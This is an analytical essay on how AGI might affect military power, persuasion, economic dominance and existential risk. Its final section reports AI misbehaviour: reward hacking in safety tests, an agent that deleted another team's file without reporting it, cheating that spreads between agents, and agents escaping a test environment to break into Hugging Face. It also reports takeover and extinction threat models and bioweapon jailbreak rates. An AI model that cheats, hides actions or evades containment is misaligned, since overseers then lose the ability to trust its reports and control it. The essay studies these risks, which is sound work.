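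Speed also leaves less time to check each target. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have less than a minute and a half for each, while twenty teams sharing the work would have about half an hour. If one target in a hundred is wrong, 13,000 strikes would hit the wrong place 130 times.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Newsweek reported that press accounts citing US officials blamed it on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. By November 26 the Pentagon had not released its findings.

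It is therefore too early to call Minab an AI error. If the intelligence was out of date, a better AI might have detected the conflict with newer information if it had access to it, but somebody would still have had to act on the warning. A faster system using the same outdated records would have approved the target sooner.

The war also gives little support to the idea that fast targeting brings quick political victory. Iran had no nuclear weapons and faced two of the world's strongest air forces. Yet the attackers were still striking five weeks after the war began, so the first few thousand strikes had not secured whatever they wanted from Iran's government. Smith, in Military Strategy Magazine, defines strategy as working out how means relate to ends in pursuit of political objectives. Maven helps an army destroy the targets it has chosen, but political victory still requires the enemy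 government to decide that giving in is better than holding out.

Lacey would reply that Maven will look "quaint" compared with an AGI that runs the decisive early battles itself. That may be right about the battles, but in Iran the attackers already had overwhelming air superiority, and more of it would not obviously have changed the government's decision.

### Drones and the advantage of defence

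Even battlefield superiority is hard to keep against an enemy that can fight back on more equal terms. Cheap drones helped Ukraine slow Russian advances, and the jamming and nets that Weisiger describes were only the first countermeasures. Both armies responded with drones guided through long fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect, and with software that can follow a target after the radio signal fails. They also built drones to hunt other drones.

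An army with AGI could win this kind of contest by countering its enemy's devices faster. Suppose two armies take turns introducing a new device, and each device works until the enemy has a counter to it. If one army needs 12 weeks to develop a counter and the other, with AGI, needs two, the army with AGI has the upper hand for 12 of every 14 weeks. If both also need eight weeks to manufacture each counter, the times become 20 weeks and ten, so the army with AGI has the upper hand only two-thirds of the time. That is still a large advantage, but its opponent gets regular chances to recover.

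Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defender once more than one state has it. Better sensors and more accurate weapons make it dangerous to be seen, and an attacker has to leave cover and cross open ground. He suggests that smarter mines that a defender could control remotely would also help the defender. The war in Ukraine fits his guess fairly well, since drones have made it dangerous for either army to advance.

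Fearon also mentions a contrary case, in which Azerbaijan used drones to help it conquer territory in Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces with much weaker drones and air defences. His guess depends on both sides having similar technology. If only the attacker has AGI, it might destroy the defenders from a distance before its soldiers have to cross the open ground.

### From a better design to a better army

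Even if AGI designs better weapons, an army can use only as many as its suppliers can make. Suppose AGI designs an excellent attack drone, but the country's explosives plants can supply only 20,000 warheads a month, so the army gets at most 20,000 drones a month. If each is as effective as two of the enemy's and the enemy makes 50,000 a month, the enemy is still ahead. Building another explosives plant would take land, machinery, chemicals and trained workers, and the enemy might bomb it.

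The drones also have to reach the front with batteries and spare parts, and units have to learn to use them alongside artillery and infantry. Even software, which needs no factory, takes time to absorb. NATO bought its version of Maven in the spring of 2025 and announced that it was fully operational in August 2026, after extensive testing. About 550 people used it in exercises at one training centre.

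Fearon adds that turning a brilliant idea into a working force takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. An air force may not want to give up pilots to pay for drones, and a factory manager knows things about the production line that headquarters doesn't. AGI could help with much of this, and a government at war can overrule a reluctant air force. But Fearon thinks that AGI's most important military effect may be on how efficiently a country makes weapons, and that success will depend more on the country's government and society than on the AI.

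If he is right, a country with slightly worse AI but far more factories could have the military advantage. China already makes most of the world's small drones. The United States might design a better drone first and still take longer to build a million of them.

These limits would weaken if AGI could run robot factories that build more robot factories, but no current system comes close to that. The limits also matter less in a short war, which both sides fight mostly with weapons they already have. A better weapon design comes too late for such a war, and better software for existing weapons matters more.

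### Persuasion

Persuasion, the third route, would avoid most of these problems because nobody has to build anything. Mueller writes that the powers enthusiasts expect from AGI include tools that could "manipulate and reprogram adversary political systems". A state with such tools might get a rival's voters to end an alliance or its soldiers to stop fighting.

AI is already better at persuasion than very skilled people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and Oxford compared AI with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because they show that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell a researcher.

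A secret persuasion campaign against another country would look more like the experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026). The experiment included 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

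So the most effective method is hard to use on an enemy's population. If a hostile state could get 5 percent of citizens to sit through an open conversation, and each conversation had the full 21-point effect, average opinion would move by about 1 point. To move it by 21 points, the state would have to reach everyone, while opponents made their own case, probably with AI. The effect might also fade, or be smaller on a question such as whether to surrender, because people feel more strongly about that than about an economic policy.

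One point could decide a close election, and over a billion people now use AI, so whoever controls a popular chatbot has an audience that no earlier propagandist had. A government elected through such influence might drop an alliance. That would be a serious loss for the country, but it falls far short of controlling what its people believe.

These experiments tested current models, and AGI might do better. It could learn what persuades each person, or focus on a few generals and ministers instead of millions of voters. But current models already beat expert human persuaders, and the covert campaign still achieved very little. This suggests that much of the limit on persuasion is how often people will listen and how firmly they hold their views, and greater skill may not change either.

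Fearon calls it "fanciful" to think that AGI could quickly make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted. He expects more division and distrust instead. A state could use that division to slow a rival's response in a crisis, since a divided country finds it harder to mobilise. But the state would have much less control over what happened next, and a public that trusts nobody wouldn't trust the state's messages either.

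### A short war over Taiwan

The three methods would be most dangerous together, in a surprise attack with a limited aim. Fearon considers a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start, when they are already vulnerable to its missiles. A cyberattack could delay the American response by a few days, and a propaganda campaign could increase doubts in Washington about whether to fight. These effects would not have to last long if Chinese troops could take the island quickly.

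A brief lead in AI could matter most here, because China would be using missiles and ships it already has, and the defenders' best responses take time. They can spread their aircraft and missile launchers across more bases, keep them moving, and set up spare communications, but they have to do it before the attack.

Even so, China would have to carry an army across more than 100 kilometres of water, where ships are hard to hide. If Taiwan and the United States had similar AI, better targeting would help them sink those ships. If they lacked such AI, China might win the opening battle and still face a blockade, a long war or resistance on the island.

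## Could AGI's economic effects shift world power?

A country can become dominant without winning a war. If AGI made its economy grow much faster than every other country's for long enough, it could end up with most of the world's output and with the factories it would need to equip large armies with well-designed weapons.

AGI's economic effect on world power depends partly on how much it would raise growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could cause "explosive growth", in which the world economy grows by 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate. At that rate, output would double in a little over two and a half years.

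### Why growth might explode

A company can use its profits to buy more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers. This limits growth, because each extra machine adds less output when there are too few people to run the machines. If AI and robots could do people's jobs, investment could also expand the workforce, and the extra output would pay for further expansion.

Research would strengthen this loop. An economy that doubled its factories, robots and AI workers should roughly double its output, since it could build a second copy of itself. It would also do twice as much research, and both copies could use the results. New ideas get harder to find, so doubling research raises productivity by only about 25 percent, on the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the US economy. Output would therefore rise by a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, and growth would speed up with each round of investment.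 Shortages of land or energy might weaken the effect, but in their model growth still accelerates if doubling the machines and AI workers would by itself raise output by more than about 60 percent.

They also argue that the economy could grow quickly without any new research, because AI workers might be cheap. They put the cost of an AI that can replace one worker at about $15,000, based on 2023 computing prices and a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. At that price, an economy that invested 20 percent of its income could grow by 30 percent a year. But if the brain does ten times as much computing, which is within the range of estimates, the economy would have to invest all its income. The $15,000 figure also leaves out the cost of robots.

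Finally, automation could cause a large one-off jump in output. If AI did 90 percent of all tasks at almost no cost and people moved to the other 10 percent, output might rise a hundredfold. That would mean growth of 58 percent a year if the rise took ten years, but less than 10 percent a year if it took fifty.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the idea that AGI would cause explosive growth. They think it unlikely that regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, misalignment or faulty statistics would prevent such growth, and very unlikely that any of the other four would. Physical limits, for example, look distant, since energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yet they conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth has only about an even chance. Obstacles that are each unlikely to prevent it can together produce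 those odds. If nine independent obstacles each had a 7 percent chance of stopping it, at least one would do so about half the time.

### The work that AI can't do

The most serious objection is that a few tasks AI can't do could hold back everything else. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks "weak links". A hospital that can diagnose instantly still needs someone to sit with a confused patient at night, and more diagnoses won't replace that person.

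Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. In their model, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $s$ is those tasks' share of the economy and $\sigma$ measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, an infinite supply of it would raise output by only about 2 percent. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, which they use as a rough figure for all cognitive work, would raise output by less than a fifth with $\sigma$ at 0.3, the value they prefer.

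These figures are so small partly because the calculation assumes that displaced workers don't take other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, 50 percent more of that work would get done, and output would rise by nearly 80 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu assume such a move to get their hundredfold jump. But retraining a programmer as an electrician takes time, so the early gains would probably fall somewhere in between.

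Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might unfold. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite incomes are impossible, so the model must fail before that point, but it shows that growth could become extremely fast once machines can do every essential task. The figures are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines have taken over since 1920.

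In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also get much faster results in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their simulation, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work elsewhere. They say in a summary, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that automating just 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, though it might take decades to build up. The six-year and 13 percent figures both leave out weak links, which the researchers consider important, but they find that growth can still explode with weak links if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

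So the dispute is largely about how long essential work will need people. Physical work is the obvious kind that may keep needing them, but checking AI's output may be another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is the cost of having people verify what AI has done. This fits the freelance tests, in which AI produced attractive designs with faults that people had to find.

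### What forecasters expect

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts published between 2023 and 2025. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, while Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points. In a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI automates everything within 20 years and growth reaches about 18 percent a year. Epoch AI's model gives 30 percent. After a decade, an extra 0.07 points a year would leave an economy less than 1 percent larger than it would otherwise be, while growth of 30 percent a year would make it almost 14 times its starting size.

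Much of this range comes from different assumptions about what AI can do. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, so his figure is of little use for predicting AGI's effects. Epoch AI's model assumes that automation continues until it is complete, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he didn't expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

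*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, is more revealing because it asked economists to assume very capable AI. The 69 economists gave a 14 percent chance that by 2030 AI would run businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots would do nearly all industrial tasks. Even in that case, their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent a year, compared with 2.5 percent overall. They expected slow growth partly because power plants take time to build and earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity.

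The 3.5 percent forecast seems too low for that scenario, which leaves very few weak links. The economists were also very uncertain, giving a range of 1 to 7 percent. But even 3.5 percent growth would shift power if only one country benefited. The American economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 than at 2.5 percent growth, which would help the United States compete with China but not let it dictate terms.

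### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate stay the same size relative to each other, but if AGI makes larger economies grow faster, the larger one's relative lead increases.

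Suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and the two share nothing. An economy that starts at $Y_0$ then has an output after $t$ years of

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t},$$

where $k$ sets the pace. The table starts with a 60 to 40 split and gives the leader 3 percent growth in the first year.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Rival's output | Rival's growth rate | Leader's share |
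|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 4.3% | 50 | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

The leader has about 86 percent of total output when its own output has grown tenfold, and 98 percent when it has grown a hundredfold. The rival's output never falls and almost triples, but it becomes small next to the leader's. Most of the change comes in the last few years. If the leader's growth started at 10 percent instead of 3, its output would grow tenfold in nine years.

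Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade freely and share technology grow more like one large economy. If the two economies in the table traded and shared technology this way, both would grow at the same rate and the split would stay at 60 to 40. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. Davidson's argument applies only to a country or bloc that starts with more than half of world output.

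He thinks the United States could get there by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The American share is already about a quarter, so it can't grow eightfold, but if American output rose from a third of everyone else's combined to eight-thirds, its share would be about 73 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could also try this together.

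But no country makes everything it needs. For example, if the United States stopped trading, it would have to reinvent the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. The leader might also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

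### What the leader would have to prevent

Davidson is less sure how to answer the problem of copying. Discovering a technology is hard, but followers can buy it, steal it or reverse-engineer it.

Suppose a rival gets every new technology five years after the leader, and the two economies would otherwise split their combined output 60 to 40. If technology adds 3 percent a year to output, the delay raises the leader's share to 63 percent. At 30 percent a year, the same delay raises it to 85 percent, while a one-year delay raises it to 66 percent. The rival therefore has to copy technology faster as growth speeds up, or its share will shrink much further.

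To keep the delay long, the leader's government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. It would have to limit foreign access to its AI to prevent distillation, keep robots and chips from its rivals, and stop spies and hackers. All this would make the leader poorer at first, and the companies would lobby against it. Davidson thinks such an effort is most likely from a small group that has seized power, or from an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls against authoritarian countries.

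Factories would be an even harder problem for the leading country. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most valuable if it helped people abroad. Davidson imagines it telling German workers how to build robots with machines they already have. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany.

Britain's experience supports both sides. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually gave up. Britain's share of world output still grew enormously, but it didn't become permanently dominant because other countries industrialised too.

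A lead might last longer if the leader used it to take something that others couldn't copy. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could stay ahead even after its rivals matched its technology. But it would have to claim that energy before they could. Davidson also leaves out the possibility that rivals would use force to stop a country from outgrowing them.

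In the version of the argument that seems most plausible, an American-led bloc tries to exclude China. But China makes its own AI and already has far more factories than it would need to start using that AI. The bloc would have to keep China years behind, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models are only months behind.

### The economy in late 2026

The American economy shows little sign of explosive growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over the whole year it rose only 2.4 percent, close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. It fell by 0.1 percent in manufacturing, where the effect should appear first if robots were already building more robots on a large scale.

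Employment has changed little overall. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, according to HRD America, though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Fortune's December article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that companies had blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs since May 2023, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the earlier trend. In August, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no widespread job losses, but said the AI employment gap for young workers had widened to 19 percent.

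Investment looks much more like the start of a boom. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 by Tom's Hardware's count. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, Fortune reported. Its third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier, according to The Next Web, but the company still made a large loss.

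Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes research that estimates the chance of a boom from AI firms' investment plans. The estimate depends on strong assumptions, and companies can all be wrong at once, as railway investors were in the 1840s. Building data centres also adds to economic output before anyone uses them, so some of today's growth would occur even if AI turned out to disappoint.

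### Why the data fit both views

People who expect AI to spread slowly can point to how little most workers use it. In November 2025, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work, but only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it daily, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Ding's theory that countries gain most by spreading a technology widely would predict modest effects at this stage.

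AI's contribution to growth would also look modest at this stage if it were rising steeply. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year, and that its contribution rises by another 0.1 points each year on a slow path but doubles each year on a steep one. In the third year, AI adds 0.3 points on the slow path and 0.4 on the steep path. That 0.1-point gap is smaller than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest revision, which raised annual productivity growth from 2.1 percent to 2.4 percent. In the ninth year, AI adds 0.9 points on the slow path and 25.6 on the steep path.

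Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation compares three futures: one in which AI eventually does everything, one in which 3 percent of tasks always need people, and one in between. Growth in the three is indistinguishable for 75 years and then completely different, so early growth data couldn't show which future is coming. Their faster simulation is easier to check because it begins with growth of 4.2 percent. American business output rose only 2.6 percent over the past year, so the economy as a whole isn't yet improving the way computers did.

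In July 2026, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Korinek, one of the organisers, told Lichtenberg (2026) that "we are driving in the fog". National productivity figures may be among the last indicators to show a change. Better early signs would be robots that replace factory workers cheaply, or AI that can finish whole projects without anyone checking the work.

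### Wages, taxes and foreign AI

Explosive growth could make a country rich while leaving most of its people poor. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would sharply reduce workers' share of income, but that wages could rise or fall. If output grew tenfold while workers' share fell from 60 percent to 3 percent, total pay would halve. If output grew a hundredfold, total pay would rise fivefold. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, wages fall by about 85 percent once automation passes a threshold.

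Windfall Trust reports on research suggesting that workers with the last jobs AI can't do may face the highest risk of automation, even though they might expect to become very valuable. Their high pay gives companies a strong reason to replace them, and their work produces the data needed to train the replacement.

Workers' share of American business output has already fallen to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. The 60 percent figure that Kulveit and colleagues use covers more of the economy. AI may have contributed to the decline, but the figure alone doesn't show how much. Real hourly pay still rose by 0.7 percent over the past year.

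Governments that depend on taxing wages would have to change their tax systems. Suppose a country produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages taxed at 30 percent and 40 to profits taxed at 15 percent. The government collects 24. If AI doubles output to 200 but wages fall to 40, the government collects 36, which is more money but only 18 percent of output instead of 24 percent, and many more people may need support. The government could raise taxes on profits, though companies might then move their computers to other countries.

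A country that relies on foreign AI could do worse. If the extra 120 of profit in this example goes to a foreign AI company that pays no tax there, the government collects only 18, even though output has doubled. The government might also hesitate to tax or regulate a company that its hospitals and factories depend on. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that governments may have less reason to listen to their citizens when they need their citizens' work less.

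Who benefits would depend partly on competition. Davidson expects a single AI company to take most of the gains from working with German factories, but if several compete, the factories might keep most of them. A good open-weight model would also limit what any supplier could charge, because a customer would pay extra only for the difference in quality.

Even if AI is cheap, a foreign government might order its companies to stop supplying it during a dispute. This could give the United States or China great influence over countries that depend on their AI, even if neither economy ever outgrew the other. A dependent country could protect itself by keeping an open-weight model running on its own computers, ready to take over essential services at short notice.

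## How strong is the evidence for existential danger?

A country that fell far behind economically would lose influence, but its people would survive. A danger to all of humanity is harder to study because no AI has ever taken over a country. Researchers instead test how current models behave, work out what it would take to kill everyone, measure how much AI helps people with dangerous biology, and ask experts to estimate the risk.

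### How often current models cheat

AI models sometimes get a high score without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

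The example comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Six of the results show how widely the models differ.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
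| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

More capable models don't necessarily cheat more. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. In its cyber tests, with 475 runs for each model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The rate hardly changed as the models improved. Researchers suspect that training methods matter more than capability, CyberScoop reports, and the wide range of rates among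 Google's models fits that explanation.

If so, developers can probably reduce cheating a great deal. But OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and if each agent did one task, even a 0.8 percent rate would mean about 80 cases of cheating.

Those 80 could also influence the rest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Vaid told some agents that any work passing the visible tests would count, and 33 percent of them cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. They may have taken the instruction as permission, so that figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. The comparisons between groups are more informative. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no earlier work.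 In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This matters more for existential danger than the cheating rates do, because it suggests that rewarding a model for one kind of cheating can make it more likely to break rules in general.

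### From cheating to taking over

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a warning that minor cheating is a sign of worse trouble when more is at stake. One incident in July supports this warning. A group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They harmed an outside company, but their only reported goal was a better score.

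To take over, an AI would need a goal that lasts beyond its current task and that is easier to achieve with power. It would have to pursue that goal for months, hide what it was doing, get money and computers, and keep running while people tried to stop it. Current agents seem far from this. According to *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, surviving a determined effort to shut them down appears well beyond what agents have so far shown they can do.

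In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment that Bengio chaired, similarly judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were getting better at relevant skills such as working autonomously. Models have improved a lot since then, so the finding about their progress now deserves more weight.

The cheating tests therefore support the claim that developers can't yet reliably make AI do what they intend, which is one part of the argument about losing control. They are little evidence that an AI would seek power or that it could defeat everyone who resisted.

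Low cheating rates are only mildly reassuring, because leading models can often detect when they are being tested. A rate of 0.8 percent could mean that OpenAI has largely solved this problem, or that its model recognises this kind of test.

### Could AI physically kill everyone?

In 2025 a RAND team examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Working with an engineer and a mathematician, he started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, because even a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

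Nuclear war would fall short of causing human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

Disease was a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the RAND team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves. RAND didn't determine how likely extinction was in this case but didn't rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

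The team found that warming from carbon dioxide alone wouldn't cause extinction, since people could move toward the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The world makes more plastic than that each year, though an AI would have to get the gases produced without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard but not impossible for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to have that goal, control the necessary physical systems, and have enough human help and secrecy to finish. It would also have to keep itself running after society collapsed. Robots and automated factories would make that easier, so the conclusion could change as they improve.

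The study found two possible routes to extinction and could not confirm its hypothesis, although critics often cite it as evidence against extinction. It does show that an AI could not kill everyone by accident, or quickly with existing weapons.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a takeover would require far fewer deaths than extinction. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million people. An AI that gained control this way could then kill everyone over any length of time, or never do so and still deprive humanity of its future.

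The objection is right that RAND left a gap by deliberately excluding catastrophes that people survive. But the Dutch example makes conquest look too easy. The German army had already invaded and was winning, and the 0.01 percent figure leaves out the soldiers who died fighting the Germans. An AI would need a comparable way to force people to obey.

The Observatory also points out that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods that humans thought of. No list of methods could therefore prove humanity safe, but this isn't evidence that a fourth method exists. One reader replied that the critics should have given an example.

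### Help with biological weapons

People could use AI to cause a catastrophe long before any AI could do so by itself. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects AGI to affect physical security mainly by giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. He thinks that if AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. He is slightly less worried about states, because they can deter one another and would struggle to protect their own people from the disease. He hopes that AGI would be equally good at designing vaccines.

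Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that isn't known to cause disease. About half could use the leading AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

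Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 percent, compared with 55 percent), but the difference could have been due to chance. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.6 times.

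We can learn even less from the trial about the models of late 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it had often given them wrong advice. This partly explains why the beginners struggled, and newer models gave more accurate advice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reports that the company's newer models have also become better at interpreting the results of routine experiments, though they still have weaknesses. But neither study put a new group of beginners in a laboratory, so we don't know how many more would now succeed.

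A lot depends on how much of this work people can learn only by doing it. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, and its examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the difficult chemistry needed for a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn dangerous skills alone, but making explosives is a different task from growing a virus. The low completion rates in the 2025 trial suggest that many beginners still find the biology very hard.

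AI companies have become more cautious since then. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Companies add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, and they can do so as a precaution, so Anthropic's September decision doesn't prove that beginners can now make weapons.

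The safeguards aren't perfect either. In Gray Swan's tests, attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. A company can also monitor its own servers for misuse, but not what people do with an open-weight model after downloading it.

This evidence makes a deadly attack more plausible, but an attack that killed millions would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. Human extinction would still require something like the pathogens in the RAND study, and nearly everyone who might want to use such a weapon would also die from it.

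### What experts believe

In autumn 2026 some prominent researchers gave alarming estimates. Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far higher.

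Larger groups have given lower figures. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events.

| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
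| AI experts in the same tournament | The same | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, caused by AI | 5% (median) |
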